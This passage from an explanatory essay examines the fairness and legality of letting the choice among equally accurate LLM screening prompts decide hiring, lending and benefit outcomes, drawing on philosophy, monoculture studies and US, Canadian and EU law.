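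The answer works only if job applicants have claims. As Piller notes, Broome gives no complete theory of where claims come from, but he mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude among other sources. A private employer owes strangers very little on any of these grounds. Perhaps it takes on a duty when it advertises requirements and invites people to spend time applying, but that duty seems more like a promise to judge them on those requirements than a duty to interview them.

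Whether applicant 5 has a real complaint then depends on what the claim is to. If it is to an assessment based on qualifications, prompt A provided one, badly but on the same terms as everyone else's. If applicants have a claim to the interview itself, in proportion to their qualifications, then 5 has a real complaint, because 4 was no better qualified and got an interview. Piller raises a similar difficulty about scarce medical treatment. Young patients have a stronger claim than old ones if the claim is to a reasonably long life, but an equal claim if it is only to medical care.

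Premise 4 is much more secure for public benefits. Someone who meets the conditions for a disability payment usually has a right to the money, and paying that person does not normally mean refusing another. If an eligible person loses the payment because of the order of the criteria in a prompt, the office has failed to give them what it owed. Tossing a fair coin would not have excused the office either. Loans fall in between, since a lender has no general duty to lend but can often approve one more person without refusing another.

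A lottery among all applicants shows that randomness isn't the main complaint. Suppose the employer ignores the résumés and draws five of the ten names at random. Everyone has an equal chance, anyone can check the draw, and nobody loses because of how a prompt is worded. But on average the draw would be right about only five of the ten applicants, compared with eight for prompt A. Most qualified applicants would object. On Broome's account, equal chances are unfair to them if their qualifications give them stronger claims.

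For unequal claims, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim gets a larger chance but a weaker one still gets some. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible. In his example, one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. It seems wrong to run even a 1 in 1,000 risk that the medicine goes to the second person. Piller agrees that the stronger claim should win when the gap is large, and argues that Broome's theory, properly read, implies the same. When the gap is slight, Piller thinks a weighted lottery is a good idea. Picking one of the four prompts at random would give applicants 1 to 3 a guaranteed place, 4 to 7 an even chance and 8 to 10 no chance. That is a kind of weighted lottery, but it is fair in Broome's sense only if the share of prompts that favour an applicant matches the strength of their claim.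 Applicant 6, who is unqualified, has the same chance as applicant 5.

### A manager who picks the prompt afterwards

Now suppose a manager runs all four prompts and looks at the results before choosing one. Applicant 6 is the manager's friend and advances only under prompts A and B, so the manager chooses A.

Every applicant went through the same prompt, and the prompt is defensible. The shortlist is the same one an honest manager would have got by picking A without looking. Nobody could detect the favouritism by reading the prompt or checking its accuracy. But applicant 7, who would have taken the friend's place under C or D, has a much better complaint than if the manager had been honest.

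The difference is that the honest manager had no reason to prefer A, and the dishonest one had a bad reason. Endicott says that the prospect of a bribe may look like a reason for an official to act, but that the law should treat it as no reason. Friendship in a hiring decision is similar. Choosing blindly can even be a protection, because it leaves no room for bad reasons. Some people defend immigration lotteries on the ground that they "sanitise" selection in this way, but Al Hashmi's *Lotteries and Immigration* concludes that lotteries are not ideal even for keeping bias out. An employer can get some of the same protection more simply by committing to a prompt before the applications arrive.

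The example also shows how much power having several defensible prompts can give a manager. By choosing among A, B, C and D, the manager can decide whether applicant 4 or 5 advances and, separately, whether 6 or 7 does. The ambiguity, 40% here, is also the share of applicants whose outcome the manager can determine.

Some philosophers object to the power itself, whether or not anyone abuses it. Writers in the republican tradition, most prominently Philip Pettit, say that one person dominates another by holding power over them that can be used at will. In their standard example, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Ahmed instead says in *Arbitrary Power* that arbitrary power is power set up to express the traits of a caricature tyrant, or to let its holder express them, and that this resemblance makes it objectionable.

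A hiring manager has far less power than a slave owner or a tyrant, and most applicants can try another employer. A person who depends on the only benefits office in the country is more exposed. But the idea of domination accounts for an objection that the four premises leave out. If the manager can secretly switch prompts after seeing the results, then even applicant 4, who advanced, has something to object to. To address this objection, the organisation has to make sure that no one can choose a prompt based on who it advances, and that someone outside the hiring team can check. It does not have to find a reason for preferring prompt A.

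### Human assessors disagree too

An employer might reject the whole argument because it would also apply to human recruiters. Another competent recruiter might have accepted the same applicant, and there is usually no reason to assign the file to one recruiter rather than another. But people have not concluded that ordinary hiring wrongs every applicant it rejects.

The figures give this objection some support. Roy and colleagues' experts agreed with the intended ranking of two résumés 79.6% of the time. If each expert had that chance of matching the intended ranking on every pair, independently of the others, two experts would contradict each other on about 32% of pairs. The real rate is probably somewhat lower, because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs. By comparison, switching between any two of Castleman and colleagues' prompts could have led GPT-5 to contradict itself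 on at most about 12% of unequal pairs. The two studies used different résumés but built them in much the same way.

Other models do worse. With Gemma 3 12B, two of the same prompts differed so much in accuracy that they must have disagreed on at least 27% of unequal pairs. An employer may well reduce the role of luck by replacing recruiters with a good model, but may not with a weak one.

Human inconsistency does not show that the applicant's complaint is unfounded. Rejected applicants may always have had this complaint without being able to prove it. An employer cannot have a recruiter read a file ten times with no memory of the earlier readings, but it can run ten prompts on the file overnight. It can therefore identify applicants whose outcomes depend on the prompt before it rejects them, and not knowing is a weaker excuse when checking is so easy.

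People also sometimes disagree for reasons. Lee and colleagues describe selective admissions as a judgement among competing goals with no single correct answer. Two officers who differ about an applicant may weigh hardship and grades differently, and each could explain why. Two prompts that list the same criteria in different orders involve no such difference. But human discretion can also follow a pattern that is worse than random variation. Lee and colleagues cite research on a bail reform in Kentucky, where a risk score set the recommended default. Judges were more likely to override that default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

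Recruiters at different firms also judge applicants differently, so one firm may accept an applicant whom another rejected. That advantage disappears if the firms share a prompt.

### What lay people think

Philosophers' intuitions about coin tosses may not match those of the people affected by the decisions. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 American adults recruited online. After learning about multiplicity and passing a comprehension check, each participant read about one of eight uses of AI. Four had high stakes, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits, or putting employees on probation based on monitoring. The other four had low stakes, such as airline upgrades or removing fake reviews. None involved hiring or lending, and the survey described trained models, not prompts.

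Participants answered four questions about fairness on a seven-point scale. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts as often as the first did but agreed with the first model less often, and answered the same questions again. Average ratings did not change significantly, whatever the stakes. Within that average, ratings of whether the system would make good and fair decisions fell slightly, by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system at all rose by 0.13.

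The researchers had expected ratings to fall. They suggest that the experts who worry about multiplicity may be wrong, or that the participants may not have seen the problem, which is hard to grasp from a short lesson. The result counts at least somewhat against the view that most people consider a system unfair merely because an equally good rival exists.

Participants did care about what happens when the models disagree. Each made eight choices between two randomly selected ways of handling such cases, some of which carried a small extra cost. They chose to let a human expert decide in 79.5% of the comparisons that offered it, more than for any other option, and its lead was larger when the stakes were high. They also chose training a more complex model more often than chance would predict. They chose a random outcome in only 27.9% of the comparisons that offered it. Participants also disliked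 keeping the original model's decision, though they usually preferred it to a random choice. An organisation does this by default when it never looks for alternative models.

These preferences conflict with Broome's case for lotteries. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the presence of machine learning makes people think there must be some way to learn the best answer, which makes a lottery seem crude. People may also value the predictability of a single model, or imagine dealing with it repeatedly. The survey did not ask for reasons, so these remain guesses. The preference for human experts is easier to understand, but it may come from overestimating how much experts agree. If two recruiters would disagree on roughly a third of close comparisons, the decision on a disputed file would still depend on the luck of which recruiter received it, although the applicant could at least ask that recruiter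 for a reason.

None of the participants learned that their own result depended on which model the organisation had picked. Meyer and colleagues expect that fairness ratings would fall if participants knew this.

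## When one prompt decides for many organisations

A rejected applicant gains much less by trying another employer if both employers bought their screening software from the same supplier and kept its default prompt. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one company, HireVue, in May 2023. That figure doesn't show how many customers shared a model or a prompt, but keeping a default is the kind of choice that people make by convention.

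### Creel and Hellman's argument

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender usually wrongs nobody, but the same arbitrary rule can be wrong when a whole sector applies it. In one example, a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Creel and Hellman conclude that a rejected applicant who calls this arbitrary is best understood as claiming that the rule serves the manager's own aims badly. One mistaken rejection doesn't show this, since every method makes mistakes. The applicant would have to show that, on the available evidence, another method would serve the manager better overall.

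But even a manager who uses a bad method may not have wronged the applicant. The complaint now amounts to saying that employers owe it to applicants to pursue the employers' own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think they do. They allow that an employer wrongs applicants by rejecting them for their race, and may wrong them by ignoring criteria it advertised, but the wrong in those cases is discrimination or a broken promise.

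Now suppose that every employer adopts the shoelace rule. Someone without purple shoelaces can no longer find work anywhere. Creel and Hellman hold that shutting a person out of an important part of life is objectionable under many moral theories, and that such a serious harm needs a justification. The shoelace rule has none, because it doesn't help the employers. A rule that does help them has some justification, but perhaps not enough. On this view, a rule like this wrongs people because every employer uses it, and arbitrariness matters only because it leaves the harm without a justification.

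A defensible prompt is not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, because it serves the employer's aims as well as any other. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this point about equally good models in *Allocation Multiplicity*, and add that using one of them may still be unfair because it is used repeatedly at scale. A supplier can therefore defend its default prompt by saying that it works, but so does every other defensible prompt, so this doesn't justify using one of them everywhere. If the supplier could avoid shutting people out while giving up almost nothing, it has a poor excuse for not doing so.

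### Ten employers and one applicant

Suppose a borderline applicant passes under half of the defensible prompts and applies to ten employers. If each employer chooses its prompt independently, the probability that all ten reject the applicant is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same prompt, the probability is 50%. The applicant averages five passes in both cases, but with a shared prompt the applicant passes either all ten or none.

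Between these extremes, the probability of rejection by all ten employers depends on the number of separately chosen prompts. If seven employers keep the supplier's default and three choose their own, there are four such prompts, and the probability is about 6%.

| Share of prompts the applicant passes | All ten reject: ten separate prompts | All ten reject: seven share a prompt | All ten reject: one shared prompt |
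|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% | 50% |
| 90% | Practically zero | 0.01% | 10% |

Employers that write their own prompts may still use the same language model. The 0.1% holds for an applicant who passes half the prompts, because that pass rate already reflects the shared model. But sharing a model affects how many applicants have that pass rate. If the model misreads a certain kind of résumé whatever the instructions, applicants with such résumés will be rejected under all ten different prompts.

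The 0.1% figure also applies only to a person whose own pass rate is 50%, not to a group whose average is 50%. If applicants' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average is still 50%, but about one applicant in eleven will fail at all ten employers even when each employer chooses its prompt independently. Most of these applicants pass few prompts anyway.

### Evidence of shared rejection

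Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The best data from real hiring come from pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants through online games. Bommasani and colleagues analysed its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. On average, pymetrics' models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat this as rejection because managers were unlikely to look at those applications again.

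Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% failed at all four, and of those who applied for ten, 4% failed at all ten. If decisions were independent and everyone faced the average rejection rate, these figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. Forty-two models served more than one employer, but few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Most of the overlap in rejections therefore came from different models assessing the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. The situation is similar when different prompts assess the same résumé with the same language model.

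The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. They then simulated people applying to more positions than they really had, limited to positions that shared applicants with their own. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

These results do not prove that the shared supplier caused the extra rejections. Weak applicants are rejected repeatedly even when employers decide separately, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies had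 decided independently. But its designers tried to make the fictitious applicants equally appealing, so it lacked the weak candidates who would fail everywhere, and the difference between the two results may be due as much to the applicants as to the software.

Different language models also tend to reject the same people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random, and 75% if they had all used one model, because they would all have interviewed the same quarter.

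Using different models therefore greatly reduced shared rejection but left much of it in place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 20% may have been unsuitable. The simulation varied the model, not the prompt. Using different prompts with one model would probably help less, since that model's mistakes would affect them all. Newer models may also be more alike. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses, and more accurate models agreed more often. But the newest models in this research date from 2024.

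Agreement of this kind is hard to interpret because models will fail together on questions that are hard for everyone, even if they share no particular flaw. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed answers from 72 models and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess agreement, because a question that all of those models got wrong counted as hard. The excess agreement reappeared when they added more varied models.

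When every model rejects a résumé, the applicant may be weak, or the models may all be making the same mistake. Finding out which is true requires evidence from outside the models, such as careful human ratings or later job performance.

### Whether more people end up without a job

If the same people fail everywhere, that doesn't necessarily put more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that, with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. If ten employers share a ranking and each has one job, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on. The calculation for ten employers instead assumed that each one advances everybody who passes its prompt.

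This reply is strong for jobs but weaker for interviews, because only one employer can hire a particular person but all ten can interview them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people from goods that one person can receive from many sources, and give the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor. They also argue that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some practice and encouragement. But employers don't always go back to the rejected applications when their favourites accept other offers. Some advertise again or leave the post empty. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as a caveat, and it could leave somewhat more people without work.

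Sharing a model can even help some applicants. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm could hire one person. When all firms used the same model, people who found jobs got ones they liked better, because anyone with one offer tended to have several. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. A variety of prompts would therefore favour people with the time to send many applications. Firms did worse when they shared a randomly chosen model, because they hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

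Creel and Hellman's argument is stronger as a claim about who loses out and for how long. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would keep the same people out of work year after year, because a decent one responds to new qualifications and recent performance. That is true of people whose qualifications change, but a borderline applicant with an unchanged résumé will keep getting the same answer from a shared prompt.

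### Drawing the prompt at random

To break up the repetition, Creel and Hellman propose drawing at random from several good models for each decision. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, develop the idea for goods such as jobs and medical treatment. They adopt Broome's view that unequal claims call for a weighted lottery, and add that a score is only an uncertain estimate of a person's claim. One of their schemes uses a lottery only near the cutoff. With 100 places, the top 50 people would get one, and the next 100 would enter a draw for the other 50. In simulations where most claims were close to average and a quarter of people could succeed, this scheme reduced the expected benefit by about 2%. When there were more than two organisations, it also reduced the share of people rejected by all of them by more than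 20%.

Another scheme from Jain and colleagues fits prompts better. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of Swiss unemployment data to decide who should get help finding work. People whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter received help automatically. A lottery allocated the remaining places, with each person's chances depending on how many versions had placed them in the top quarter. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, but the share going to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. With another type, it allocated 74% of the places and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

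A supplier could do something similar with prompts. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh and colleagues object that training many versions of a complex model is impractical for a company such as HireVue. Writing ten prompts takes much less work, although the supplier still has to test them. The software could then draw one prompt at random for each application. The borderline applicant would face ten separate draws at ten employers, and the probability of ten rejections would fall from 50% to 0.1%, even though all ten employers still used one supplier and one model. If the supplier instead drew one prompt for all its customers, the probability would stay at 50%.

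Drawing a separate prompt for each applicant causes two problems when places are limited. In the earlier example of ten applicants, each of the four prompts advances exactly five people, but separate draws could advance anywhere from three to seven. People competing for the same job would also be assessed under different instructions. Drawing one prompt for each vacancy avoids both problems and protects someone who applies to several employers just as well.

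Neither kind of draw makes any single decision better reasoned. Suppose that 1,000 people who each pass half the prompts all apply to ten employers. On average, 5,000 of their 10,000 applications fail, with or without the draw. But with separate draws, about one person is rejected by all ten employers, compared with an average of 500 under a shared prompt. This is an improvement if a first interview matters more to someone than a tenth, as it does for most people looking for work. It doesn't address the objection that each unreasoned rejection is a wrong in itself.

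The draw would also complicate explanations. Creel and Hellman write that an explanation can help to keep out forbidden reasons such as race, let people correct wrong facts, and show them how to do better next time. If the supplier records which prompt it used, an explanation can still serve the first two purposes, but checking for discrimination means examining ten prompts instead of one. Hedden and Raghavan count easier detection of discrimination as an advantage of a single algorithm. Advice on how to improve would become less reliable, because an applicant who fixes what counted against them under one prompt may be assessed with a different one next time.

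A lottery can also pass over a clearly stronger candidate, which was Hooker's objection to Broome. Drawing at random from only defensible prompts gives some protection, since a candidate who passes all of them can't be rejected by the draw. But a candidate who passes nine prompts out of ten, and is probably well qualified, would lose one application in ten by bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates any chance. They add that even if it does, spreading chances more widely may not be fairer. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

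The strength of this objection depends on what the draw is compared with. The person who passes nine of the ten prompts would do better under a majority vote among the prompts than under the draw. But under a shared default prompt, they run a 10% risk of being rejected by all ten employers, because the default may be the one prompt that rejects them.

Choosing a prompt at random does not help a qualified person whom every prompt rejects. *Allocation Multiplicity* points out that there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants. A few prompts for one model will produce only a handful of these selections. In the paper's healthcare case study, choosing among equally good models still left out some of the same people. If a language model scores people with career breaks too low under every prompt, the employer needs a different model or a person to read their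 applications.

Jain and colleagues don't recommend randomising every kind of decision. They exclude criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts of the case, not in comparison with others. The same reasoning applies to disability payments. If the prompts disagree about a claimant, the office should find out whether the person qualifies.

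## What the law means by an arbitrary decision

In most legal systems, public bodies must act rationally and have reasons for their decisions, so a disability office that lets the wording of a prompt settle a disputed claim may be breaking the law. Private employers and lenders generally have no such duty, so an employer that settles a disputed job application this way usually isn't breaking the law. The exceptions come from specific rules, such as a ban on discrimination or a requirement that lenders explain why they refused credit.

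In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process binds states and their agencies, including school districts, but not private companies. Similarly, Ganesh and colleagues explain in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not directly apply to disputes between private parties, which come under human rights codes instead. Two people rejected by the same software under the same prompt can therefore have different legal positions if a public agency rejected one and a private company rejected the other.

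### Reasons and the record

American courts can set aside a federal agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the test the Supreme Court set out in 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its action. The action is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. Judges do not ask whether they would have made the same decision. They review the whole record, meaning everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The agency cannot defend itself with reasons it thought of afterwards.

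*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) shows what this can mean for a prompt. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 research and arts grants worth over $100 million. A member of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, had pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and used one standard prompt to ask whether each project related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), requiring a yes or no with a brief explanation. The staff member did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, with an explanation that only summarised the project and ended with "#DEI".

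The government first produced a record of 27 documents, none of which showed that anyone had used generative AI. McMahon held that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on ChatGPT. Someone challenging an agency's decision can cite this ruling to support a request for the prompt.

The grantees won the case because the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no authority to make them. None of these grounds depends on what another prompt would have returned, so the case did not settle whether prompt multiplicity makes a decision arbitrary. The prompt was also hard to defend. Asking whether a project relates "at all" to DEI sets a much lower bar than asking whether DEI is its main purpose, so the two questions amount to different policies. No American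 court appears to have ruled on whether a decision is arbitrary because an equally good prompt would have reversed it.

### What an equally good prompt would prove

Suppose a federal agency refuses a benefit using prompt A, and the claimant shows that the agency would have approved it using prompt B, which is equally accurate. The outcome then depended on a choice of prompt that the agency had no reason for, although the refusal may still have been correct. The claimant could argue that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem because it never checked whether a harmless rewording of the prompt would change its answers.

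The agency would probably begin with Vermeule's point that it had to choose something. It could also deny that B is equally good. A few hundred test cases may be too few for either side to prove whether it is.

If the claimant ran prompt B after the decision, the agency could point out that the result is not part of the record, because the decision-makers never considered it. This more technical answer could hurt the claimant's case more. A claimant who can get the prompt early enough should therefore submit the result during the agency's appeal process, when officials still have to address it. If the agency ran several prompts itself, their results should already be in the record, and the agency would have to explain why it followed A. This gives agencies a reason not to test a second prompt, although an agency that never tested one has a weaker reply to the charge that it ignored the problem.

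The rule against after-the-fact reasons helps the claimant. If the prompt lists work history before medical evidence, the agency can't defend that order in court by saying that work history matters more, unless someone chose the order for that reason at the time.

An agency that had tested its prompt and had an official examine close cases would probably win. It would have a much harder time if it knew that its prompts gave different answers about the claimant and refused the benefit without further review. Its explanation would then rest on the prompt's overall accuracy, which doesn't show how accurate the prompt is across the disputed cases. Even if the agency lost, the court would normally tell it to decide again rather than award the benefit itself.

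### The Houston teachers

Procedural due process gives people a fair chance to contest a decision that takes away their life, liberty or property. A job or benefit counts as property here only if the person already has a legal claim to it. A teacher whose contract allows dismissal only for good cause has such a claim, but someone applying for a teaching job does not.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on a case brought over teachers who faced dismissal because of scores from a secret algorithm. The software subtracted the statewide average growth in test scores from the growth of a teacher's students, then divided the difference by its standard error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The teachers' expert said there was no meaningful difference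 between −2.01 and −1.99, which fell into different categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS, the software company, treated its method as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with far more access than any teacher had. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score. Correcting it meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

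The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers in an earlier case who had lost their jobs over drug tests and had no urine samples left to retest. An appeals court had held that due process entitled the controllers to run their own tests. The Houston judge reasoned that the teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores, and refused to throw out their procedural claim. SAS could keep its secrets, but if this made a fair challenge impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

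This was a ruling before trial, and the case ended in a settlement. According to a union press release reproduced by the education historian Diane Ravitch in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

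For the procedural claim, the judge called a score accurate if the software had calculated it correctly from the right data, following the company's own method. Whether the score measured good teaching was a separate question. In this narrow sense, a result is accurate if the office ran prompt A correctly on the right file, even if a claimant shows that prompt B gives a different answer.

Checking for that kind of mistake should be easier with a prompt than it was with the Houston software. The office can give the claimant the prompt, the file, the settings and the model version, and anyone with access to the model can rerun the prompt. This doesn't work if the supplier keeps the prompt secret or has withdrawn the model. If answers vary between runs, a single rerun may also be inconclusive.

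The teachers also made an argument much closer to prompt multiplicity. They said the scores varied greatly with the choice of model or test, among other flaws, and so had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers. The judge assumed these criticisms were correct and still rejected the claim. Under rational-basis review, the lenient standard that applies, governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". A prompt that judges 80% of people correctly would easily pass. A claimant could point out that when an equally accurate prompt disagrees with it, the prompt is right only half the time, but courts applying rational-basis review look at the policy as a whole.

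A rival prompt might be more useful in a procedural claim. Courts deciding how much protection is due consider the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take something away, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help. A second prompt would identify claimants for whom that risk is unusually high, and having an official examine their cases would be a fairly cheap safeguard. The agency could reply that claimants already get a hearing before an official who looks at all the evidence, which would be a good answer if the official really reconsiders the case. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

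### Unequal arbitrariness in Canada

A person rejected by a private employer has no due process claim and usually has to rely on anti-discrimination law. Ganesh and colleagues argue that in Canada, arbitrariness can itself count as discrimination if a protected group bears more of it than others do. They discuss trained models, but their argument applies equally to prompts.

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from an ethnic minority and 100 from the majority. Prompts A and B are equally accurate, and each advances 50 people from each group. Both advance the same 50 majority applicants, but they agree on only 30 of the minority applicants they advance. The other 20 are different people under each prompt. Ambiguity is therefore 40% for the minority and zero for the majority. Disparate-impact claims in the United States usually start with a comparison of selection rates, which would reveal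 nothing wrong here because the rates are equal.

Canadian courts and tribunals use a three-part test from *Moore v. British Columbia*, a Supreme Court case of 2012. The person complaining must show that:

1. they have a characteristic that the law protects;
2. they suffered an adverse impact;
3. the characteristic was a factor in that impact.

A rejected minority applicant easily meets the first condition. For the second, Ganesh and colleagues rely on a 1989 Supreme Court definition of discrimination, which covers burdens that fall on only one group, whether or not anyone intended them. In their view, the burden is unpredictability. Minority applicants have more trouble than majority applicants working out which jobs are worth applying for and how to improve their chances, because their results depend more on the employer's arbitrary choice. If the employer updates its system, an applicant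 who gained experience to satisfy the old version may find that the new one requires another degree.

For the third condition, the researchers point to experiments in which they trained sets of 20 models using data on 2,779 applicants to Canadian companies. The models in a set disagreed more about women than about men. The researchers conclude that group membership determines who faces more arbitrariness. A difference in averages does not show this, since the women may simply have been closer to the cutoff. But the applicant only has to show that the characteristic was *a* factor. Such a claim would need evidence like the racial gap in ambiguity that Marx and colleagues found in predictions of violent rearrest.

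Even if all three conditions are met, the employer can still win by justifying the practice. It would have to show, among other things, that the practice was reasonably necessary. This would be difficult if the employer knew of another equally accurate set of prompts that treated both groups alike.

The second condition is the most doubtful. Few applicants from any group know how stable an employer's decisions are. Until the employer changes the prompt, the same résumé keeps getting the same answer, so a minority applicant can learn as much from a rejection as anyone else. In the example, switching prompts takes interviews from 20 minority applicants and gives them to 20 others in the group, so the group loses no interviews overall. A tribunal might therefore find no adverse impact. But under the Supreme Court's definition, burdens and lost opportunities are separate harms, so equal selection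 rates should not automatically defeat the claim. Ganesh and colleagues had no real cases to draw on, and no Canadian court appears to have decided the question.

They accept that anti-discrimination law does not help if the arbitrariness is unrelated to a protected characteristic, even when a whole sector uses one model and the same people fail everywhere. They suggest that competition law might help by preventing one supplier from dominating, for instance by stopping developers from solely owning training data. This would probably help less when the arbitrariness comes from prompts, because competing suppliers can build their products on the same language model.

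### Accuracy for "specific persons" in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places duties on organisations that develop AI systems, which it calls providers, and on those that use them, which it calls deployers. The rules are stricter for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to report how well a system performs for particular individuals, and that predictive multiplicity is a suitable measure of this.

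Their argument combines three articles. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not define accuracy. The European Commission has told the bodies that write technical standards to treat accuracy as a system's ability to do its job, which is broader than the share of correct predictions. Article 11 covers the technical documentation that providers prepare for the authorities. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation must include the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 covers the instructions that providers give to deployers and also mentions performance for specific persons.

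The researchers conclude from this that a single overall accuracy figure is not enough. They argue that equally accurate models can't make a reliable prediction about a person when they split evenly on that person. They recommend that providers give deployers a tool for calculating each person's conflict ratio, and that deployers involve a human when the ratio is high.

The Act's wording only partly supports this reading. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must cover performance regarding "specific persons or groups of persons", and only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues replace "or groups of persons" with an ellipsis when they quote this passage. A provider could report separate accuracy figures for male and female applicants and say it had complied. The researchers could answer that "specific persons" must mean something different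 from "groups of persons", or the Act would not mention both.

They acknowledge other difficulties. The Act does not say which individuals a provider should assess, and a provider testing its product before sale can't know who will later apply for a job with one of its customers. They therefore propose a tool that covers everyone, but they admit that their advice goes beyond deployers' current duties. A provider that follows the technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but when the researchers wrote, the standards were unfinished and it was unclear whether they would address individual performance. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also treats the application of Articles 13 and 15 as an open question.

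A low conflict ratio also does not show that a prediction is accurate, since all the models can be wrong about the same person.

Applying the argument to prompts requires deciding who is responsible for them. The Act regulates whole systems, which combine a model with other components, so a prompt built into a supplier's screening product is plausibly part of the system. An employer that builds its own screening tool by writing a prompt for a general-purpose model may be both provider and deployer. An employer that substantially modifies a supplier's system takes over the provider's duties, but it is unclear whether rewriting the prompt counts as a substantial modification.

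None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, including employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
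| Systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier that launches a screening tool in 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged to private employers for years without meeting the duties. The regulation does not specify whether a new prompt is a significant change in design. Because the duties do not yet apply, no court has ruled on whether they cover disagreement between prompts.

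### Which claims depend on a group disparity

The Canadian claim is the only one discussed here that requires proof of a disparity between groups:

| Legal basis | Who it applies to | What is at issue | Is a group disparity needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary-and-capricious review (US) | Federal agencies | Whether the agency gave a satisfactory explanation | No |
| Procedural due process (US) | Public bodies | Whether someone with a protected interest had a fair chance to contest its loss | No |
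| Rational-basis review (US) | Public bodies | Whether the policy has any rational link to a legitimate aim | No |
| Human rights codes (Canada), as Ganesh and colleagues read them | Employers, including private ones | Whether arbitrariness burdens a protected group more | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 11, 13 and 15 (EU), as Frohnapfel and colleagues read them | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Whether the provider reported performance for specific persons | No |

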